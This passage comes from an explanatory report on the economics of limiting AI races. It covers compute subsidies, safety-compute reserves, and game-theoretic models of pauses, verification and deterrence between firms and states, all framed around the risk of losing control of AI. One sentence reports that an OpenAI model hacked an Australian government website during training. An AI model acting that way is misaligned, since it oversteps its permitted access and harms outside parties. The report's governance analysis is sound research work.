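A minimum share keeps up with growth better than a fixed sum of money. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a 5 percent share provides twice as much compute for safety in that time, whereas the ten states would have to renegotiate a fixed sum. But the company's capability research can also double, so the share controls the balance between safety and capability research and doesn't limit the speed of development.

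### When cheap compute makes AI safer

A subsidy ceiling reduces danger only if subsidies increase it. That isn't obvious, because a developer can also spend cheap compute on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this choice. An outside party, such as a government or a cloud provider, sets the price of compute. Each developer then decides how much to buy and how to split it between performance and safety:

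p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance and safety, and p is the resulting performance. The odds that the developer avoids a disaster are s, so s = 9 means nine to one, or a 90 percent chance. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, α and β measure how strongly its results respond to more compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

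A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. If anyone causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a loss. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

For two identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster doubles its compute for both purposes. If θ is 0, its odds improve by a factor of 1.41 and the chance rises to 92.7 percent. If θ is 1, the chance stays at 90 percent. If θ is 2, the odds worsen by a factor of 1.41 and the chance falls to 86.4 percent. In the full model, developers can also change how they split compute between the two purposes, but the threshold is still α/β.

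A ceiling that makes compute more expensive for everyone would therefore help in the second case and do harm in the first. Jensen and colleagues cite some benchmarks on which safety improves predictably with more compute, but note that researchers have studied this relationship far less for safety than for performance. Passing such benchmarks may also be weak evidence about the disasters in the model.

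A large enough subsidy to only one developer brings the chance of a safe outcome close to 100 percent, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely, since the race continues with more compute. Even a large subsidy does not have this effect if developers value advanced AI for its own sake, because the winner would keep pushing for performance without any competition. Nine of the ten states would also have to accept that the tenth controls the technology, a danger that the model leaves out.

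Subsidies can also backfire when developers differ. In one example, one developer is twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and a subsidy halves the price of compute. If safety gets moderately harder to achieve as performance improves, subsidising the stronger developer is best, because a bigger lead lets it compete less hard. If safety gets much harder to achieve, all the subsidies tested are worse than none. When there is little conflict between safety and performance, subsidising the weaker developer can be better, because a developer that falls far behind cuts corners on safety.

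Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more careful developer reliably helps only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is almost trivially easy. If the two developers differ only a little, the subsidy may make the rival reduce its safety effort by more than the careful developer can make up for.

These findings come from solving the model for many chosen values, not from proofs. The model also assumes that developers know each other's situation, choose only once and cannot enter or leave the race. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying cheap compute offered in return for a promised level of safety. That would differ from the subsidies above, which developers can spend on either purpose, but someone would have to check that developers kept the promise.

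### Penalties, rewards and too much caution

A government can also penalise unsafe work or reward safe work. Jensen and colleagues report an earlier finding that taxes and subsidies can both reduce risk, but that only taxes can over-regulate, slowing useful innovation. That finding comes from a model in Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, in which the incentives come from careful developers, not a government. These developers slow reckless ones down, for example by reporting misconduct, or speed up other careful ones by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer who takes it.

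Suppose developers that skip precautions work 1.5 times as fast. When the prize is large, two developers do better if both are careful, provided that skipping precautions carries a chance of losing everything above 33 percent (1 − 1/1.5). But a reckless developer beats a careful one to the prize, so caution spreads through the industry only when that chance is above 78 percent (1 − 1/4.5). Penalties and rewards are useful when the chance is between these two figures. Below 33 percent, penalties can slow down developers who would have done better by going fast. Rewards avoid this problem because they speed up careful developers without slowing anyone else.

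However, a disaster in this model harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also caused outsiders harm worth nine times the prize, skipping precautions would be worthwhile overall only when the chance of disaster was below 3.3 percent. The original figures therefore overstate the risk of over-regulation for accidents that cross borders.

Later work looked for less harmful penalties. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* finds that penalising only developers that break a promise to be careful avoids over-regulation where risk is low, and produces more safety than penalties without promises where developers are too reckless. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) compares the two approaches and also favours penalties that depend on a promise.

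The economist Li Gan reviews two other models, which add competition over time, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms moves them towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that share the risk of a disaster. They find that the firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and that secrecy about what each has achieved makes it harder for both to slow down.

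### How domestic caution can raise global risk

A national limit does not bind foreign rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At that speed, it uses 50 percent of its compute to make AI more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers.

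In each country, the danger per month of a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger of using AI at its current capability, k is the danger of developing more capable AI, and S is the safety knowledge gained so far. Slowing AI development gives safety researchers more time before each advance but also prolongs the danger from systems already in use, so it helps only if the first effect is larger.

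The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader, closing about 10.6 percent of the gap in capability each month. Learning from the leader provides 81 percent of its early progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. In a simpler version with constant research speed, where copying is at first four times as fast as the follower's own research, catching up also takes about twice as long as the original lead (5 × ln 5 / 4 times).

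Gan tests several rules that bind only the leader while the follower continues at full speed. A risk ceiling slows the leader whenever its monthly danger would exceed a set level. A model lag makes developers use older models for their research. Without a follower, these rules reduce the leader's risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent respectively. With a follower, they can increase the global risk:

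| Rule in the leading country | Global risk if the first country to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both countries run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Model lag | 87% | 97% |
| 25% of compute for safety, the extra taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety, 70% for customers | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
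| 12-month pause with all compute for customers | 71% | 96% |

The ceiling and the lag slow the leader mostly near the end, when its AI is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, so two countries end up running very capable systems instead of one. Fixed shares spread the delay more evenly. If the compute for safety is taken from customers, the leader is not delayed at all and keeps its whole lead.

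The finding that domestic caution can backfire depends on the middle column's assumption that the first country to finish makes both safe, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If both countries' dangers continue until each has finished, the ceiling makes almost no difference, the lag lowers the risk slightly, and the safety share taken from customers no longer helps. Fixed shares that slow capability research reduce the risk under both assumptions, but only to 86 percent in the harsher case.

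Sharing safety knowledge greatly reduces the global risk in that harsher case. With fixed shares of 7.7 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety, the risk is 90 percent. It falls to 51 percent if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 35 percent if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the follower's position from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes other values, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The follower also never reacts to what the leader does. The table shows how a rule can backfire, but not how likely that is.

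### Reserving compute for safety

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks how a regulator should set fixed shares for a single developer in a similar scenario. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise get during the 18 months. No advance may arrive more than 12 months late, a deadline that stands in for a foreign rival.

Extra compute for safety can come from the compute that serves customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get but delays nothing. Taking it from research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but customers wait longer for better AI and for the compute that will be freed when the research is finished. Which source involves the smaller loss therefore depends largely on how much of that freed compute customers could use.

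The regulator may have to choose a rule before knowing how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, including safety work that is only a quarter as productive as expected and knowledge that partly stops applying to stronger models. For each rule, Gan calculates how much higher the risk would be under each possibility than if the regulator had known which possibility was true and chosen the best rule for it. Gan recommends the rule with the smallest worst-case gap.

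If customers can use all the freed compute at once, that rule gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers. If they can use none of it, the shares are 41, 14 and 45 percent. In the standard case, the risk falls from 75 percent to 58 percent with the first split and to 55 percent with the second.

In this model, fixing the shares in advance does little harm as long as safety work does not also make AI more capable. The chosen rule is then within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant rule tested, so a common body could bind itself without losing much flexibility. If safety work does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points, because the work then causes less delay and the regulator could have chosen more of it. Risk can still be high when the gap is small. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as expected,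 the risk is about 97 percent even under the recommended rule.

The timing of a safety reserve can matter more than its exact share, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. When customers can use all the freed compute, a rule that reserves 25.8 percent for safety early on and 5 percent later reduces the risk to 52 percent at the same limit on lost services. But the regulator would need a reliable way to tell when AI had reached the point where the share should drop.

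The recommendation also depends on how developers use compute now. If capability research takes more than about 64 percent of it, taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much customers could use. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal work, so it isn't conclusive, but it supports taking compute from research.

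A minimum share of compute for safety would be hard to audit, because an inspector could count the chips and still not know which work was for safety. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but it based this on rough labels for a single week. It also plans its compute as one pool.

### Investments that a limit leaves out

A limit on one activity can discourage investment in another. Harstad's *Climate Contracts* (2012) studies countries that agree on emissions but not on investment in green technology. A country that invests can cut emissions more cheaply, so the others will ask it for deeper cuts at the next negotiation. Countries foresee this and invest too little when the agreement is short or about to expire. In *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (2016), Harstad finds that a short agreement can be worse than none. Longer and tougher agreements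 reduce the problem.

The same thing could happen with safety floors. In the rescue example where the common body always pays for repairs, cutting exposure costs one state four times as much as it costs the others. If the treaty sets the floors that are best for the group, that state gets 0.25 and the others get 1. Training more engineers would lower the state's cost of cutting exposure to the others' level and save the group 0.375. But the body would then raise the state's floor to 1, and the state's costs from its own exposure would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, so it would refuse the training even if it were free.

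Training would save the state about 0.09 if the body promised never to change the floor of 0.25, and 1.5 if the permanent floor were 1. As in Harstad's work, a tough and lasting limit gives the strongest reason to invest, although the state would pay heavily until its engineers were ready.

This remedy is less suitable for a compute cap. A lasting limit on emissions encourages cleaner technology, but a lasting limit on compute encourages algorithms that achieve more with each operation, which makes the cap less effective. The ten states would have to tighten the cap as algorithms improved, and developers who expected this might invest less in efficiency or hide their progress.

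### A subsidy limit that binds in law

EU treaties already prohibit subsidies and other state aid that distort competition and affect trade between member states, unless an exception applies. A government must normally notify the European Commission of planned aid and wait for approval, and the Commission can require repayment of illegal aid. The Commission decides which aid is justified, so the rules don't set a fixed ceiling.

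One exception covers important projects of common European interest. The Commission used it in 2023 to let seven countries spend up to €1.2 billion on cloud computing and edge computing, the latter of which processes data close to where people use it. The governments expected another €1.4 billion in private investment, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.2 billion of State aid*.

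Much more public money has become available since then. In February 2025 the European Commission's president announced a plan to mobilise €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", very large AI data centres. The Commission says the funding would come from a mixture of private investment, EU funds and national budgets. EUbusiness reported that an amended regulation with special funding and procurement rules took effect in January 2026.

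The call for bids, which opened on 30 July 2026, offers up to €10 billion in EU and national funding for at least seven centres, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* reports that four smaller projects could each receive up to €1 billion and three larger ones up to €2 billion each. Together the seven would have 220,000 to 600,000 specialised chips.

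How much of this money counts as state aid depends on its form. A national grant to a company usually counts. Money that EU institutions spend under their own control does not, because it does not come from a member state. A government that buys computing time it needs at the market price also gives no aid, because the company gains no special advantage. A text from the Council of the EU provides for member states and the EU's supercomputing body to make such purchases jointly. If governments overpaid or bought time they did not need, the purchase would be a subsidy.

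State-aid control can therefore stop members from outbidding one another, but it does not stop them from expanding compute together, because it is meant to protect competition rather than slow AI down. The gigafactories also serve many members' shared goal of reducing the EU's reliance on other countries, which supply more than 80 percent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure. A subsidy ceiling intended to make AI safer would need a separate test of whether the extra compute was likely to be used for safety work or for faster AI development.

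## Can rivals hold back without an enforcer, and what does enforcement add?

The European Commission can make a member state recover illegal aid, but no authority can order the United States or China to slow AI development. Rivals without an enforcer might still hold back if they all fear the same disaster. Economists' results differ on whether that fear is enough, mostly because the models are built on different assumptions about how a rival responds when one side slows down.

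### Two firms and a safety threshold

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress on AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The danger continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

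Before any disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is ½. If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 per period, but both are exposed to disaster. If both pace, which means advancing exactly as fast as the safety threshold, profits grow at 0.5. If disaster arrives at a rate of 0.9 per period once the firms pass the threshold, it has about a 59 percent chance of happening within a full period. For each unit of current profit, all future profits are then worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 under pacing and 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345 under racing.

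In general, joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The actual danger may grow as the firms move further past the threshold. The effective hazard is the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5.

Both firms prefer pacing, but that doesn't mean either will start. Slowing from full speed to half speed reduces a firm's profit growth by 1, which is half of α. If its rival slows too, the firm regains 0.5 because it loses less business to the rival. A firm that slows alone regains nothing, and it reduces the danger only if it is ahead, and then only until the rival catches up. Against a rival that always races, a leader would slow down only if the effective hazard were above 1, or above (1 − g)α in general.

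| Effective hazard | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.4 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.4 | Only pacing |

In the middle case, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Suppose one firm is exactly at the safety threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. The leader gets 0.345 if it races all along. If it slows down, it gets about 0.37 if its rival also slows down after catching up, but 0.340 if the rival keeps racing.

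A leader that paces also has to give up its lead, which may be harder for a government to accept than for a firm in a model. The strategy works only if safety is not too far behind. If the risk is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, two equally capable firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about an eighth of a period. Otherwise they would keep racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while the danger continued.

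Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing would be the only outcome at a constant risk of 0.9. But the model assumes that the threshold rises by itself, so it leaves out free-riding on safety research. It also has only two firms, whereas voluntary agreements among the ten states broke down beyond three members. On the other hand, the firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that they would hold back more readily if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

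### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

If one firm stops holding back, its rival sees it pull ahead and speeds up to match it. The first firm has then taken on the danger without gaining a lasting lead, so no enforcer has to punish it.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a harsher strategy, in which both firms race forever after any breach. This can sustain pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing, unless the danger is so great that the threat to race isn't credible. But Barrett's objection about treaties applies here too, because after a brief breach both firms would prefer to abandon the threat and go back to pacing. The matching strategy avoids this problem because returning to pacing is already part of it.

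A company can match a rival only if it can see what the rival does, and AI companies often have more capable models internally than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and deploying it. During the delay, the rival can't see the model, and the model produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly races builds a lead that its rival can't erase later, because by then both are developing at full speed.

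With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9, pacing survives only if the delay is at most about 0.61 of a period. At a risk of 0.6, the limit is 0.09. Pacing survives any delay if the risk is above 1, and fails even with the shortest delay if the risk is below 0.5. Transparency therefore matters most at intermediate levels of risk.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. For example, a firm could admit embedded evaluators, outside experts such as those from the testing organisation METR, who follow its work from within. These evaluators wouldn't need the power to punish, because the firm's rival would respond to what they reported.

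The assumption that a model is harmless until deployment is doubtful, because an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website during training. If hidden models are already dangerous, a firm that understands the risk has less reason to race in secret, but other people are exposed to the danger before they know there is a race.

### When waiting only lets the rival go first

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much bleaker conclusion. Two states compete to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the states divide a prize V, of which the second state gets a share S. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

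first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state wants to go first once the upper line exceeds the lower one. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels out, so the state deploys once the prize is worth more than I/((1 − 2S)π), no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deployment costs 8, the system is safe with 80 percent probability, a catastrophe costs each state 100, and the winner takes the whole prize. A state would rather deploy than let its rival deploy if the prize exceeds 8/0.8 = 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds (8 + 20)/0.8 = 35. If the prize is 20, a state expects to lose 12 by deploying and 20 if its rival deploys, so it prefers to deploy. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". If a catastrophe cost each state 1,000 instead, the region would extend from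 10 to 260.

The problem is worse if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. A state that believes its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 percent would deploy once the prize reached 3.75, instead of 10. In that case, a worse potential catastrophe even makes the state deploy sooner, because it has more reason to keep the rival from going first.

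The algebra is correct, but it compares deploying with only one alternative, letting the rival deploy. If neither state deploys, both get 0. With a prize of 20, a state that was sure its rival would wait could therefore wait too, instead of deploying and expecting to lose 12. Tan leaves out this possibility because the model starts with the race already under way and the rival's acceleration taken as given.

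Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. In a nuclear standoff, waiting preserves the peace, so the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the cost of war. The same formula gives 35 in the AI example, and the two cases differ only in what the state expects from waiting.

A disaster ruins both sides in Tan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, so the shared catastrophe doesn't explain why they disagree. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down, watch each other and speed up again, and a firm that falls behind still earns money. In Tan's model, deployment is a single irreversible step, the loser gets almost nothing, and waiting only lets the other side go first. Present competition looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, because several companies keep overtaking one another with new AI systems. It would look more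 like Tan's if one system could give its owner lasting control.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs. If the deploying state had to pay 200 for an unsafe system, twice each state's loss from a catastrophe, the threshold in the example would rise from 10 to 60. At that level, deployment benefits the two states together. Guaranteeing the second state about 42 percent of the prize would have the same effect. Either measure requires an authority that can collect the money.

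Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that nobody may be left to collect a debt after one. Tan therefore proposes that a state forfeit its deposit as soon as it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. However, Tan's formula assumes that the state loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 40 would be enough in the example, because a 20 percent chance of losing 200 is an expected loss of 40.

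The effect of monitoring here depends on the stage of the race. Early on, proof that the rival is far from deployment lets a state take its time. Near the end, proof that the rival is about to deploy may lead the slower state to rush out an unsafe system. Fudenberg and Koh find no such danger from transparency, but their race has no final step that decides the outcome.

### Why the type of game matters

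People who think an AI race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that the race fits this description only if the risk of losing control of AI is low enough.

In the essay's model, both sides get 0 if neither builds superintelligent AI. If either side builds it, the winner gains what the loser loses, unless the AI escapes control and destroys both. If both build it, each is equally likely to win. The table shows the expected payoffs when winning is worth 1, losing −1 and destruction −9.

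| | 5% risk of destruction | 20% risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| One builds while the other pauses | 0.5 for the builder | −1.0 for the builder |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| One pauses while the other builds | −1.4 for the one that pauses | −2.6 for the one that pauses |

At a risk of 5 percent, a side does better by building even if it knows the other will pause. At 20 percent, it prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. The best response to a pause switches from building to pausing at a risk of 10 percent, or 1/(1 + 9). Game theorists call the 20 percent case a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other's help.

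As with the ten states, an agreement needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it needs only proof that the rival is pausing. The essay concludes that a treaty would not strictly need enforcement in a stag hunt, and that the hard part is verification and assurance.

The greater the danger, the less assurance a side needs that its rival will pause. With the payoffs above, pausing is the better choice at a 20 percent risk if the side thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause. At a 12 percent risk, just above the crossover, it has to be at least 81 percent sure, so a little suspicion is enough to restart the race.

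The fear of losing to a hostile rival doesn't affect the crossover, because a side that builds alone can't lose the race. But it does mean that each side must be more confident its rival will hold back before doing so itself. If the harm from losing were 3 instead of 1, a side facing a 20 percent risk would need to be 62 percent sure of its rival's restraint instead of 44 percent.

Readers of the essay objected that winning might be worth far more than the essay assumes, for instance to leaders who hope advanced AI will greatly extend their lives. If winning were as good as destruction is bad, the crossover would be at 50 percent. Governments could also disagree about the danger. If one put the risk at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, the first would build even if it were certain the second would pause. In that case, convincing evidence of the danger might help an agreement more than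 better inspections would.

The model also assumes that a pause has no downside and that the sides choose only once, but it still counters the claim that no agreement could hold even if both sides feared losing control. According to Tan, a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly finds that restraint can become stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

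### What monitoring and a credible response add

Gan studies an agreement for the harder case, in which a party gains by cheating unless someone detects it. Under this agreement, the leader and the follower from Gan's takeoff model continue their safety research but stop improving AI capabilities for 36 months, so the gap between them stays fixed.

The possible benefits are large but uncertain. A 24-month joint pause lowers the global risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to finish makes both countries safe, but only from 99 to 79 percent if each country remains dangerous until it finishes.

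The game has four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each pays for monitoring in advance.
2. Each country either pauses or secretly continues to advance.
3. If only one country cheats, inspectors discover it at a random time, which comes sooner on average with more monitoring.
4. If the discovery comes early enough, the honest country can restart its own programme or keep waiting. The time it has to act before the cheat's advantage is decisive is the response window.

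Before the cost of monitoring, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats successfully, it gets 3.2 and the one that keeps pausing gets 0.6. These payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one cheats successfully and gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is assumed to be 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both race, for example, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

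A country that cheats gets 3.2 if inspectors don't discover it in time, and ends up in a race worth 1.0 if they do. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5, the payoff from cooperating. The response window is 12 months, the time the follower would need to catch up at the start of the pause. Inspections that took 31 months on average to discover a violation would have a 32 percent chance of discovering it within that window. They would lower each country's payoff by 0.86, which is less than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so both would join.

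An agreement can hold only if each country gains at least as much from cooperating as it loses from the monitoring needed to deter cheating. Even then, the countries may race if each expects the other to cheat.

### Why the agreement has a clock

The response window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power. A follower that starts to cheat later has more chips and can make the same progress in less time, so inspectors have to be quicker.

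| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of the monitoring needed, per country | Payoff from cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At the critical response window of 6.89 months, monitoring costs exactly the 1.5 that each country gains. The follower's catch-up time falls below this window after month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but both countries would rather race and get 1.0 than pay for inspections.

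Gan also varies the terms of the agreement:

| Terms | Catch-up time needed in months | Last month of support |
|---|---|---|
| Standard example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| One month's delay before a restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Matched safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 13.79 | Never |

With matched safety research, the follower does as much safety work as the leader while both comply. Gan estimates that this reduces the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent in the game. Both countries then gain more from cooperating, are less tempted to cheat, and are willing to spend more on inspections. A safety requirement can therefore prolong a pause in capability research if verifying it raises monitoring costs by no more than 27 percent.

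The 31.8-month figure for cheaper monitoring is the end of the period the game covers. By then, only 4.2 months of the 36-month pause remain, too few for a cheating follower to catch up before the leader restarts.

An agreement between similar countries is harder to sustain. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. This is less than the 6.89 months required, so the agreement couldn't start unless monitoring became cheaper, and halving its standard cost would be enough. If the countries were also equal in capability, the result would depend on how large a secret lead had to be to be decisive. If it had to equal the first 12 months of full-speed progress, support for the agreement would last until month 12.4, but if it only had to equal the first six months, support would never begin.

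### A threat that may not be credible

Deterrence in this game is fragile. At the lowest level of monitoring that makes honesty worthwhile, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating. The agreement therefore relies on both governments making roughly the right calculation.

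It also relies on the honest country being willing to restart the race after it discovers cheating. In the standard example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But if a race carried a risk of catastrophe above 53 percent, waiting would be better. The cheating country would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The honest country's threat would then lack credibility, as does a common body's threat to refuse a rescue.

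When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the takeoff scenario, in which a race carries an 80 percent risk, the threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research. At the standard monitoring cost, the agreement can then last only until month 10.4. So greater danger can undermine this kind of agreement, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes restraint easier.

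Gan says that the values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence, and that the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The game covers one decision at a time and leaves out renewal and renegotiation. Its inspectors never raise false alarms, and their findings are public. The game accounts for the resources spent on monitoring, but not for the military or commercial secrets that inspectors might expose.

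The 12-month response window for cheating by the leader is also an assumption. If that window shrank as compute grew, and 12 months of full-speed progress by the leader were decisive, support would end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

Gan assumes that the leader loses its position when the follower overtakes it, which makes cheating by the follower decisive. But in the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the final stage of AI development first. For cheating to be decisive, the follower's temporary lead would therefore have to be valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it against the leader before either country finished.

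### Who joins and who punishes?

In Gan's game, both countries have to pay for monitoring before the agreement starts, so neither can leave the cost to the other. Larger groups may find this harder to arrange. Suppose one of the ten states exceeds its compute cap, and sanctions would make it comply. The sanctions cost 4 to impose and are worth 1 to each of the other nine states. Together the nine would gain 9, but a state that imposed the sanctions alone would pay 4 for a benefit of 1, so each would prefer that another state did it.

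Economists call this second-order free-riding. A second-order free-rider keeps the rules itself but leaves others to enforce them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* includes such behaviour in its model of an AI race. Developers compete in pairs and tend to copy strategies that have done well. An agreement to take precautions takes effect only if both accept it, and developers can follow any of five strategies:

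| Accepts the agreement? | Behaviour in the race | Punishes a partner that breaks the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Safe if the partner also accepts, otherwise unsafe | Yes |
| Yes | Safe if the partner also accepts, otherwise unsafe | No |
| Yes | Always unsafe | No |
| No | Always safe | No |
| No | Always unsafe | No |

The developer in the second row is the second-order free-rider. As long as nobody cheats, it does exactly as well as the punisher in the first row, so nothing stops its strategy from spreading. But if most developers stop punishing, the cheat in the third row can accept agreements, skip the precautions and win.

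The temptation to let others punish depends on how much punishing slows the punisher. In the paper's main example, safe developers move at speed 1 and unsafe ones at 1.5. Punishment slows both the cheat and the punisher. If it slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by 0.3, their speeds fall to 0.5 and 0.7. The punisher is now faster and can win the race, so punishing is worthwhile. If it slows each of them by 1, the punisher stops while the cheat continues at 0.5. In the simulations, cheats can survive when punishment is this inefficient.

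The level of risk also affects which strategy spreads. Unsafe developers who refuse the agreement do best when risk is low. At intermediate risk, punishers do best, and staying outside gives an unsafe developer little advantage because punishers also skip the precautions when their partner hasn't accepted the agreement. At high risk, safe developers who stay outside do best, probably because precautions are already in their own interest and they avoid the cost of the agreement.

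In another version of the model, an outside institution punishes cheats, and the results are similar. Nobody can free-ride on the punishment, but only because developers in the model don't pay for the institution. The ten states would have to fund their own inspectors and bear the cost of any sanctions, so their treaty would need to set each member's share of those costs as well as its safety spending.

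## What happened when other groups tried limits and commitments?

The euro area is the closest real case to the union in Kehoe and Chari's model. Its founders tried both remedies at once, promising that no government would have to pay another's debts and limiting how much each could borrow.

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 bars the EU and its members from taking over a member's debts and bars the central bank from lending directly to governments. It also limits a government's yearly deficit to 3 percent of national output and its total debt to 60 percent. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines and a procedure that could end in fines.

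The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares each country's figures with four rules, which cover the deficit, debt, growth in public spending, and the structural balance (the budget balance adjusted for booms, recessions and one-off items). It doesn't account for the many exceptions that EU law permits.

From 1998 to 2021, countries met the EU's fiscal rules in just over half of all cases. The rate was 67 percent for countries with low debt and 33 percent for those with very high debt, so the rules were least effective at restraining the governments whose borrowing most worried the others. These figures slightly understate compliance because they apply some rules to years before the EU had adopted them.

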